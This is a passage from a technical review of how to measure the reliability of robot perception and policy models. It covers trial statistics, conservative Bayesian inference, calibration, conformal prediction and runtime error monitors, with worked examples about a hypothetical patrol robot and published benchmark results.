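| Different classes stay a minimum distance apart, which existing data reveal | A dark coat at night may look almost like empty tarmac |
| The data represent the operational profile | Developers often collect equal numbers of each class |
| All inputs in a cell have the same correct answer | The cells are too large because the estimated distance is too long |
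| The model does better than guessing in every cell | The detector misses everyone carrying plasterboard |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Real changes, such as in lighting, follow a pattern |
| Estimates for different cells are independent | One bad density estimate distorts many neighbouring cells |
| For images, sampling causes most of the uncertainty | The estimated operational profile is badly wrong |

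Dong and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses, and doubt that any equally rigorous method for learned components relies on weaker assumptions. For the patrol robot, a plain count of encounters relies on fewer assumptions. The cell method is more useful as a supplement, since it covers small variations of the recorded images that nobody encountered.

### What prior belief adds

An operator usually has some evidence about a detector before trials begin, such as stress tests it has passed or an earlier version that worked well elsewhere. Bayesian inference combines prior beliefs with trial results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible miss rate, which nobody can honestly provide. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the miss rate is at most 0.1%". It then finds the lowest confidence that the trial results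 would support under any complete set of prior beliefs that fits this statement.

For a clean run, the worst case is simple. Let a be the prior confidence that the miss rate is at most t, and let b be the higher limit that the operator wants to claim. The most pessimistic belief puts the miss rate at exactly t with probability a, and just above b otherwise. After n encounters without a miss:

confidence = a(1 − t)ⁿ / [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

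The table gives the number of failure-free encounters needed for 95% confidence. The prior belief is about a failure rate of 0.1% in the middle column and 0.001% in the right column.

| Prior confidence | To claim a rate below 2% | To claim a rate below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 154 | about 32,700 |
| 80% | 82 | about 17,300 |
| 90% | 39 | about 8,300 |
| No prior belief used | 149 | 29,956 |

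A 50% prior belief does not reduce the testing needed, although the final confidence now describes this detector rather than the test. A 90% belief cuts the testing by about three-quarters, but the operator needs good evidence for it, and the 8,300 encounters still required would take more than a year of nightly shifts. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) similarly concludes that the approach provides enough confidence when requirements are not too extreme, but that extreme requirements need very strong prior beliefs.

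Such beliefs are hard to justify for a learned component. Zhao and colleagues intend their cell-based estimate to help provide them, but an operator who uses it this way has to keep the data behind the estimate separate from the later trials, or the same evidence counts twice. The conclusion is also fragile, because with the 80% prior, a single miss in the 82 encounters would reduce the confidence from 95% to less than 50%.

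Someone also has to judge correctly what happened in each trial. If the patrol robot brakes and nobody gets hurt, the operator can't tell from the outcome whether it needed to brake. Salako and Muhammad describe how assessors can use simulation to work out what would have happened otherwise, though the answer depends on the simulation.

Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned with logs that record failures but not their type. In their example, a safety monitor made 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed ones. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not distinguish stopping for a shadow from driving into a person. They show that even an assessor who tries to use such data conservatively can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

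### Success rates of robot policies

Researchers who test decision models on real robots usually run far fewer trials, because someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. Many report a 95% Wilson interval, which contains every success rate p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n trials.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
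|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 24–76% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72–100% |
| 25 of 30 | 83% | 66–93% |
| 38 of 50 | 76% | 63–86% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40–60% |

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the intervals for every possible outcome of ten trials, and even the narrowest spans 28 percentage points. The 25 of 30 result comes from *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), in which a robot arm assembled a gear. The next-best method succeeded in 11 of 30 trials, with an interval of 22–55%, so 30 trials were enough to distinguish the two methods.

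Smaller differences in success rate take many more trials to detect. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *RoboLab* runs ten simulated episodes per task, so it compares policies on the whole benchmark and recommends at least 100 episodes for claims about a single task.

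*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that RoboArena, which compared policies at seven institutions over thousands of real trials, reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

An operator who knows which policy is new may bias the trials by placing the objects a little more favourably for it. The Toyota Research Institute's LBM team guarded against this by running blind, randomized trials, in simulation and on real robots, for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). They found that policies pretrained on many tasks were more successful and robust than single-task policies, and learned complex new tasks from a fraction of the data.

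### Stopping early without cheating

Researchers who find no clear winner after 20 trials of each policy may run ten more and check again. With an ordinary statistical test, each extra check is another chance to declare a difference that doesn't exist. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock et al., 2025) proposes a sequential test, called STEP, that allows repeated checks.

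The researcher chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of a false conclusion, such as 5%. STEP spreads this risk evenly over the trials. Before the experiment, a computer calculates which combinations of successes justify stopping after each trial, keeping the total risk within the chosen limit even in the worst case, where the policies are equally good. The researcher then runs both policies and looks up the result after each pair of trials to decide whether to stop.

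Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to completed experiments to see when it would have stopped:

| Task | Success rates | Trials run per policy or condition | Trials STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel (real) | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19–23 |
| Clean up a spill (real) | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8–13 |
| Put a carrot on a plate, two settings (real) | 59% and 68% | 100 | undecided |
| Put a carrot on a plate, two policies (real) | 68% and 76% | 100 | undecided |
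| Put an eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Stack cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The ranges depend on the maximum number of trials chosen, which varied from 50 to 500. In the cube task, two earlier sequential methods needed 329 and 417 trials. They did slightly better than STEP in some of the other tests, so STEP's advantage is mostly in hard comparisons. An undecided result after 100 trials is useful, since many papers would have reported 68% against 76% as an improvement.

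The towel experiment ran ten trials from each of five starting positions. It is good evidence that one policy does better from those five positions, but weaker evidence about other starting positions. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison from success or failure to continuous outcomes, such as partial completion of a task.

### Adding simulated trials

Simulated trials are cheap, but a policy may do better or worse in simulation than in reality. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this by running some trials both ways. In simplified form:

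estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials

Suppose a policy scores 0.80 on average in 700 simulations. In 60 paired trials, it scores 0.75 in simulation and 0.60 in reality. The correction is 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15, so the estimate of its real-world score is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65.

In one experiment, a robot arm picked up toy kitchen items. The real score for each of 60 objects was an average over five attempts, so the "60 trials" involved 300 physical attempts. With 700 more simulated objects, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.187 from the real scores alone. Matching this width without simulation would have taken over a quarter more real testing.

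The saving depends on how well the simulation predicts which real trials will succeed. In this experiment, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. For another policy, it was 0.59 with one set of starting positions, and the method saved about 20% of the real trials. With an easier set, the correlation was about −0.05 and the method saved nothing. Running more simulated trials can't make up for a weak correlation. Even with 50,000 of them, uncertainty about the correction kept the interval from shrinking past a certain width.

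### When a rate stops applying

A measured rate can stop applying when the mix of situations, the site or the model changes. A changed mix is the easiest to deal with. If fog becomes more common, an operator who recorded the weather in each trial can reweight the old miss rates for fog and clear weather. A new site may change the rates themselves, for example because its lamps are dimmer or its visitors dress differently, so the operator needs new trials there. Salako and Muhammad recommend that each log entry include the software version and operating conditions, down to details such as the speed range, so that assessors can select the trials that still apply.

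A software update is harder to account for, because retraining can fix some errors and introduce others. If the patrol robot gets a new detector, the operator can run it on recordings of the old 1,000 encounters, since the detector doesn't affect what the camera sees until the robot reacts. But if the developers trained it on the 20 encounters the old version missed, finding those people is weak evidence that it will find new ones. Recordings are even less useful for testing a decision model, because its actions change what the robot sees next.

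Some recent forms of conservative Bayesian inference carry evidence across an update on the assumption that the new version is an improvement, but that assumption needs its own evidence. A robot that keeps learning after deployment may have no fixed version to test. IDA, a US defence research organisation, lists such learning among the reasons the dependability of autonomous systems is hard to assure, and argues that normal testing can't cover every decision they might face.

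## How well a model's own confidence predicts its errors

A measured miss rate summarizes many encounters, but the patrol robot has to act on the picture its camera has just taken. The confidence figure attached to each answer takes little computation, but the same network produces both the figure and the mistakes, so engineers have to check the figure against outcomes before a robot relies on it.

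### Noisy data and missing knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. At night, for example, a dark coat and dark tarmac may produce the same pixel values, and no amount of training would let a detector tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. For example, a man carrying plasterboard at noon may be clearly visible but unlike anyone in the detector's training images.

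In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) explain why a robot's designer needs to separate errors caused by sensor noise from errors caused by unfamiliar inputs. Many safe controllers assume a fixed upper limit on the perception error. This works for sensor noise, but the true error can far exceed the limit on unfamiliar inputs.

Decision models also have both kinds of uncertainty. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people demonstrating a task in several valid ways, which leaves aleatoric uncertainty about the next movement. Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks as developers add relevant demonstrations. Pictures of people carrying plasterboard would help the patrol robot with the man at noon, but it needs a better lamp for the dark coat.

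An instruction can also be unclear. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) therefore scores the ambiguity of an instruction separately from the expected success of the task. A person can tell the robot which bowl they meant, but that won't help if the robot can't grasp bowls.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

A classifier computes a score z for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the scores into percentages:

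confidence in answer k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If "empty path" scores 3 and "person" scores 1, the confidences are 88% and 12%. They add up to 100% for every picture, including one unlike anything in the training data. A high confidence may therefore mean only that the other answers scored even lower.

Temperature scaling corrects confidences that are generally too high or too low. The engineer divides every raw score by one number, T, chosen so that the resulting confidences fit the outcomes on held-out data. For a detector with two classes, T = 2 turns a confidence of 88% into 73%. The top answer stays the same, so the detector makes as many mistakes as before.

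An ensemble is a group of networks, often five, with the same design but different random starting values. Suppose five detectors put the probability of a person at 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 for one picture, and all five put it at 0.5 for another. The average is 0.5 both times, but the disagreement over the first picture suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Running five networks takes about five times the computing of running one. Dropout sampling needs only one network. The engineer runs it several times, with different units switched off at random each time, and compares the answers.

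Disagreement among ensemble members is an imperfect measure of missing knowledge. Keller and colleagues note that the members often learn similar functions, and that the spread between them can follow noise in the data more closely than gaps in it.

Many robot policies generate movements partly at random, so an engineer can also sample several actions for the same scene and measure how much they vary. But if half the demonstrators reached round the left of a mug and half round the right, the samples will vary widely even though all of them are fine. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) argues that sampling mostly captures this kind of variation. Its method instead makes small random changes to the policy's weights and measures how much the actions change. On LIBERO-PRO's altered scenes, this method detected failures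 better on average than the others tested. With an unfamiliar object on a real robot, the paper calls it only "competitive".

### Calibration in three bins

If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To check this, an engineer sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. Here are 1,000 invented answers from the patrol robot's detector, with the same confidence for every answer in a bin:

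| Bin | Answers | Confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 60% | 100 (50%) | 10 points |
| Middle | 300 | 80% | 225 (75%) | 5 points |
| High | 500 | 98% | 475 (95%) | 3 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.05

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

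Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

In the low bin, each correct answer adds (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.6² = 0.36. The score over all three bins is 0.133. Lower is better for both measures.

If the detector reported a fixed confidence of 80%, its overall accuracy, for every image, its ECE would be zero. But the robot couldn't use that confidence to tell which images the detector was more likely to get wrong.

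The Brier score does reflect the loss, rising from 0.133 to 0.160. The AUROC tests ranking more directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.78 for the three bins and 0.5 for the fixed figure. A guard who reviewed the 200 least confident answers would find 100 of the 200 errors with the original figures, but only about 40 with the fixed figure, because the guard would have to pick at random.

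Poor calibration is also much easier to repair than poor ranking. An engineer could relabel the three bins as 50%, 75% and 95%, which would bring the ECE to zero and leave the AUROC at 0.78. Relabelling can't improve the ranking of a model that reports 80% for every answer, because its right and wrong answers would still have the same confidence.

### How confident robot policies are

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) tested four VLAs, and compressed versions of one of them, in simulation using four groups of LIBERO tasks. There were 22 combinations of model and task group, with 500 trials each. The VLAs choose each movement as a series of tokens, each with a probability. The average token probability before the first movement served as the confidence that the whole task would succeed.

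The table shows six of the combinations. The last column, calculated from the success rates, gives the Brier score that would result if the confidence always equaled the success rate.

| Model and task group | Success | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a fixed figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.142 |
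| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| NORA, Object | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |

The fixed figure for each task group has a lower Brier score than the policies' own uncorrected figures in all 22 combinations, so it predicts success better. The comparison slightly favours the fixed figure because it uses the exact success rate, which nobody knows beforehand. The policies' figures might still rank trials usefully after correction.

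A policy can also be underconfident. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of its Spatial trials, so its ECE of 0.162 is only possible if its confidence was mostly too low. The smallest ECEs are hard to interpret because Zollo and Zemel used 12 bins of about 42 trials each. Unless the estimate corrects for chance variation within bins, even a perfectly calibrated policy with an 85% success rate would have an ECE of around 0.04.

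One repair averages the model's confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, while the robot still follows the original wording. This reduced OpenVLA's expected calibration error (ECE) on the Spatial tasks from 0.088 to 0.053, though MolmoAct's hardly changed. A second repair fits a separate correction to each dimension of movement, such as the gripper or the rotation of the wrist. In some cases, this cut the ECE by almost 20% compared with a single correction for all dimensions.

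Calibration improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. Late in a task, the policy may have knocked over a bottle and still assign a high probability to its next movement, because the token probabilities apply to that movement and not to the task. According to *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026), averaging uncertainty over a whole run can hide a failure, because uncertainty may be low at most steps and spike only briefly near the start of the failure. The paper therefore uses the highest value from a sliding window.

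### Ranking tasks and ranking attempts

Keller and colleagues tested ranking in more depth with SmolVLA, a small VLA, on the ten tasks of LIBERO-10. They ran each version of the policy three times from each of 50 starting positions per task, for a total of 1,500 runs per version. Their own score needs only one policy and measures how far the policy's internal representation of a scene is from its representations of the training demonstrations.

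The score ranked whole tasks well, with a correlation of 0.77 between low uncertainty and success, compared with 0.75 for the best ensemble score. But the number of training demonstrations for each task correlated with success more strongly, at 0.82. The scores mainly reflected which tasks the developers had trained the policy on.

An operator usually wants to know whether a particular attempt will fail. Within a single task, the two ensemble scores and the two most closely compared versions of the proposed score predicted failure with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.61. Scores based on the spread of one policy's outputs had an AUROC near or below 0.5. The scores predict failure poorly partly because of chance. About 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting position, which no score calculated from the starting picture can predict.

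They also let the weaker policy hand over to a stronger one when it was uncertain. The stronger policy succeeded about 80% of the time. To stay within two percentage points of that rate, the weaker policy could keep only 30% of the starting positions, even with the best uncertainty score. Counting demonstrations instead would have let it keep 32%. For this policy, uncertainty was fairly useful for choosing which demonstrations to collect next, but it predicted failures poorly.

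Farooq (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, used general-purpose models to classify a robot's situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The best set-up depended on whether the priority was accuracy, reliable confidence or early warning, so a set-up chosen for one may not do well on the others.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. The basic version, split conformal prediction, works with any model, however poor its confidence figures:

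1. Hold out n examples with known answers that the developers did not use for training.
2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the true answer, so that a high score means a bad miss.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, and let q be the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. For a new picture, keep every answer whose confidence is at least 1 − q.

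With 99 examples and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.7, the robot keeps every answer with a confidence of at least 30%. If the detector gives 60% to "empty path", 35% to "person" and 5% to "trolley", the set is {empty path, person}, and the robot should stop. If it gives 95% to "empty path", the set contains only that answer.

The proof assumes that the new example is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 examples is equally likely. Without ties, the new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The set contains the true answer whenever this score is no larger than q, which happens exactly when it is among the k smallest of the n + 1 scores, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α, and ties can only raise the chance that the score is no larger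 than q.

If k is larger than n, no such score exists and the set must include every answer. A 95% guarantee therefore needs at least 19 examples before the set can exclude any answer.

The 95% is an average over both new pictures and possible held-out sets, so an unlucky held-out set can give a lower rate for as long as the robot uses it. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter threshold so that 99% of possible held-out sets would reach the target.

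### One foggy night

A guarantee that prediction sets contain the true answer 90% of the time applies to the average over all encounters, so coverage can be much lower in fog. Suppose 5% of encounters happen in fog, both in the held-out data and in use. If the sets contain the true answer in 93% of clear encounters and 33% of foggy ones, the average is 0.95 × 93% + 0.05 × 33% = 90%. The guarantee holds even though two-thirds of the sets in fog omit the true answer.

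By the same arithmetic, prediction sets that never included "person" would still be right on 99.93% of frames in the earlier 50-shift example, so the overall figure can hide a complete failure to recognize people. An engineer can avoid this by calculating separate thresholds for frames with people and frames with fog, provided there are enough held-out examples of each. The fog result is still an average over foggy nights like those in the recordings, and may not hold in thicker fog.

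If fog is more common in use than in the held-out data, the examples are not exchangeable and the proof no longer applies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this kind of change a covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes while the right answer for each input stays the same. Its example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

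Adaptive versions of conformal prediction adjust the threshold during operation. One rule changes the allowance for misses after each answer:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

Here αₜ is the current allowance, α is the target, and missₜ is 1 if the last set lacked the true answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the allowance by 4.5 percentage points, which makes the next set larger, and a correct set raises it by 0.5 points. Adding up the rule over T answers gives:

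share of misses = α + (α₁ − α_T₊₁)/(γT)

The allowance can go only slightly outside the range from 0 to 1, because an allowance below 0 puts every answer in the set and one above 1 empties it. The last term therefore shrinks as T grows. After 1,000 answers in this example, the share of misses is within about two percentage points of 10%, regardless of the weather.

This corrects the long-run average without assuming exchangeability. But the robot can still make a run of misses when the fog first arrives, and it has to learn the true answer after each picture. Yun and Azizan object to this second requirement in methods that adapt online, because a robot in an unfamiliar place usually has nobody to supply true answers. If the patrol robot drives past someone it failed to detect, it may never find out.

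### Robots that ask for help

The best-known use of conformal prediction in robotics is KnowNo, a 2023 system by Ren and colleagues. A large language model (LLM) takes a description of the scene and an instruction, proposes four options for the next step, and assigns a confidence to each and to "an option not listed here". If the conformal set contains one option, the robot carries it out, and if it contains more, the robot asks a person to choose. For tasks with several steps, each held-out task is scored at the step where the LLM assigned the least confidence to the right option, so the guarantee covers the whole plan.

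In simulation, each method had 200 trials for each of three kinds of ambiguous instruction, with a target success rate of 85%. KnowNo stayed closest to the target overall. The tests also included two real robots. One sorted toy food, with a target of 75% and 50 trials each for KnowNo and a simpler method. The simpler method adds options, most likely first, until their confidences reach a chosen total. The other robot worked in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%.

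| Robot and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The sorting robot needed help at least once in 92% of trials. A 74% success rate over 50 trials has a 95% interval of about 60–84%, which is too wide to confirm the target. In the kitchen, there is a gap between correct plans and completed tasks because the guarantee covers only the choice of plan. It assumes that the scene description is right, the robot can carry out the step, and the person answers correctly.

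A weaker model can meet the same target by asking for help more often. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the last two options on the list but still reached 87% correct plans, with a help rate of 86%. Coverage alone is therefore a poor measure of a planner's quality, and a buyer should also ask for the help rate.

Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, repeated the kitchen experiment on its 300 original tasks with a newer version of GPT-3.5 and got similar results, with 79% success and a help rate of about 80%. They then tried KnowNo and two other conformal methods on 800 harder kitchen tasks, using 100 examples for calibration. The robot mostly either never asked for help or always did. When instructions were ambiguous about objects, the options a method kept overlapped by less than 20% with the objects a person might have meant. Simply having the LLM label its answer "certain" or "uncertain"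 usually worked better.

The study measured success by looking for keywords of the intended action, which isn't the same as measuring coverage, so these results don't disprove the guarantee. But they do show that a set can meet a coverage target without distinguishing a clear instruction from an ambiguous one, much like the fixed 80%.

Later work tries to reduce the number of questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a small LLM to keep wrong options out of the set when the right one was already in it. They tested it on 400 simulated missions in a grid world, such as putting a ball next to a key, and averaged three runs. The table gives the share of steps at which the planner asked for help:

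| Target coverage | Ordinary training | CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% |

At the 95% target, about half the missions needed no help, up from 41% with ordinary training. The advantage nearly disappears at 96%, so it may not extend to the much stricter targets that safety requires.

### Confidence after the conditions change

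Zollo and Zemel summarize how opinion on calibration has changed. An influential 2017 paper argued that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated, but a 2021 study found that more accurate networks are generally better calibrated. Calibration is still difficult on data unlike the training data, and for this they cite a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues. Nearly all of their own trials used familiar tasks, so they do not settle whether VLAs have the same difficulty.

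A confidence correction fitted to ordinary data can fail under new conditions, even if the confidence moves in the right direction. Suppose temperature scaling on clear-weather data calibrates a detector so that it is right 95% of the time when its confidence is 95%. In fog, its average confidence falls to 90% and its accuracy to 70%. The same scaling leaves the detector overconfident by 20 points, because its confidence fell by 5 points instead of 25.

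Some recent results are better than this. Wang and colleagues set their threshold on the original grid world, then tested it on 80 missions with new objects, such as traffic cones and fire hydrants. Coverage was 98.1%, against a target of 95%, and the planner asked for help at 6% of steps. The target coverage isn't theoretically guaranteed when the missions change in this way. The new grid was also smaller (3 × 5 cells instead of 6 × 6), and the planner needed less help than in the original, so the new missions may have been easier.

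Keller and colleagues' scores separated heavily reworded instructions from the originals almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.99 and 1.00. But a policy may still carry out a reworded instruction correctly, so a robot that asked for help with every reworded instruction would ask too often.

### Estimating the error from outside the model

An uncertainty wrapper, a technique from Kläs and colleagues, estimates how likely a model is to be wrong from conditions the robot can observe separately, such as rain, light level or distance to an object. The engineer groups test cases by these conditions and counts the errors in each group. During operation, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and attaches that group's error rate to the model's answer, usually as an upper bound at a stated confidence.

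Suppose the patrol robot's tests include 600 encounters in clear weather with 12 misses, 300 in rain with 30, and 100 in fog with 19. The 95% upper bounds on the miss rate are about 3%, 13% and 27%. When a visibility sensor detects fog, the wrapper reports the 27% bound, even if the detector's own confidence is 99%.

Because the estimate comes from counted errors, it avoids the detector's overconfidence, and the reason for a low score is easy to check. But the wrapper can use only conditions that the robot can sense and the testers recorded. Without test cases in snow, it has no basis for an estimate in snow. It also gives every encounter in a group the same figure, so the man carrying plasterboard at noon gets the same 3% as any other person in clear weather. The models in an ensemble might disagree about him, which is a good reason to use both methods.

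## Monitors that watch a model while the robot runs

An uncertainty wrapper may report that the patrol robot could be missing 27% of people in fog. A runtime monitor compares a score like this with a threshold and raises an alarm when the score crosses it. Another part of the robot then decides whether to brake, slow down or call a guard.

### Three types of monitor

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into three types by what they check. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the robot is working in the conditions it was designed for, usually by applying fixed rules to readings such as position or visibility. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data, without examining the model. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks the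 model's internal values or output for signs of a mistake, so it can run only after the model has processed at least part of the input.

Hodge and colleagues give three road-sign examples that fit these types well. For a car designed for Europe, a Chinese road sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may contain few examples of it. A third sign may appear often enough in the data, but the model fails to learn it because of how the developers set up the training.

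The patrol robot needs all three types for similar reasons. A visibility sensor can detect fog thicker than the ODD allows. An OOD monitor might flag the man carrying plasterboard. An image of a woman in a dark coat at night may look ordinary, in which case only the OMS monitor can show that the detector is performing poorly.

Researchers use these labels inconsistently. Most published "OOD detectors" read the model's internal values or outputs. Dario and colleagues count them as OMS monitors because an alarm from one doesn't show whether the input was strange or the model misread an ordinary one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines "out-of-model-scope" more narrowly, as an input for which the model's internal representation lacks the features its answer normally relies on, so an input can be in scope even when the model's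 answer is wrong. The definitions below follow Dario and colleagues.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Many monitors look for unfamiliar inputs because models tend to make more mistakes on them. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is the wrong target, because the unfamiliar inputs are not the same set as the inputs a model gets wrong. Suppose 300 of the patrol robot's 10,000 encounters with people are unfamiliar, and the detector misses the person in 80 of those and in 120 of the familiar ones. A monitor that perfectly identified unfamiliar inputs would raise 300 alarms, 220 of them needless, and would catch only 80 of the 200 misses.

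Guérin and colleagues used image classifiers to measure how many errors a monitor misses if it only detects unfamiliar images. They paired each of three public sets of small images with nine kinds of unfamiliar data and ran two networks on every pair. They then used the known labels to simulate a monitor that recognized unfamiliar images perfectly. When the unfamiliar images showed objects of new classes, every answer to them was wrong by definition, which is the best case for this monitor. It still missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases, because the classifiers also made mistakes on familiar images. It did worse with images that were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered to fool the classifier. The share of errors missed depends on how many unfamiliar images the test includes, and a robot that rarely meets any would make a larger share of its errors on familiar ones.

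It is also hard to decide how far an input must differ from the training data to count as out-of-distribution (OOD). When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Someone has to choose the step at which the photographs become OOD, whereas anyone with labelled images can check whether the classifier's answers are wrong.

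Which monitor looks best also depends on what it is meant to detect. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that they ranked differently at spotting unfamiliar images than at spotting the model's errors. A buyer should therefore ask what share of the model's errors a monitor catches, even if the supplier sells it as an OOD detector.

### How a monitor computes its score

Many monitors measure distance in feature space. Inside a network, each picture becomes a list of numbers called features, and pictures that the network treats alike have similar features. The Mahalanobis distance compares a new picture's features z with the training average μ, and takes into account how much the features normally vary:

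D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records each feature's spread and how the features vary together. If they vary independently, the formula divides each deviation by that feature's standard deviation before combining them. Suppose one feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and another averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A picture with values 12 and 5.5 is one standard deviation from the mean on the first feature and five on the second, so its distance is √(1 + 25), or about 5.1. Other monitors measure the distance to the nearest training pictures, or record the range of each feature and flag any value outside it.

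The energy score uses a classifier's raw scores z_k:

energy = −ln Σₖ exp(z_k)

The earlier raw scores of 3 and 1, which gave a confidence of 88%, have an energy of −3.13. Scores of −2 and −4 give the same confidence but an energy of 1.87. The energies differ because energy depends on the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards. A high energy suggests that no answer fits well.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It should reconstruct images unlike its training images less accurately, so the monitor scores unfamiliarity by the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the reconstruction. This average can miss a small object. If a person fills 1% of the image and the autoencoder gets those pixels wrong by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, they add only 0.01 × 0.3² = 0.0009 to the score. An error of 0.03 in every pixel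 would also give a score of 0.0009.

Monitors can also look for disagreement between a model's outputs over time. If a detector reports a person in one frame, misses them in the next and then reports them again, the detection is probably uncertain. Many robot policies plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so a monitor can compare the old and new plans where they overlap. But these checks can't catch a mistake that the model repeats consistently. In the earlier 50-shift example, the detector missed 20 people in all twelve frames, so its output would have looked consistent each time.

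### Finding a runway from the air

Dario and colleagues compared the three types of monitor on a single task, finding the runway in a picture taken during landing. They used LARD, a public dataset that includes synthetic pictures from Google Earth Studio, and kept only the 7,868 of its 12,212 training pictures that were inside their ODD. They trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 pictures of 22 runways and tuned it on 1,458 pictures of five other runways.

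The test set was 2,212 pictures of 79 further runways. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of them, meaning that it missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place, judged by a fairly strict standard of overlap.

The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against fixed limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of no more than 10 degrees. It could not check the weather because the dataset had no weather records. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixel values were) and number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The OMS monitor recorded the range of the detector's last-layer values for correct detections and rejected values outside that range.

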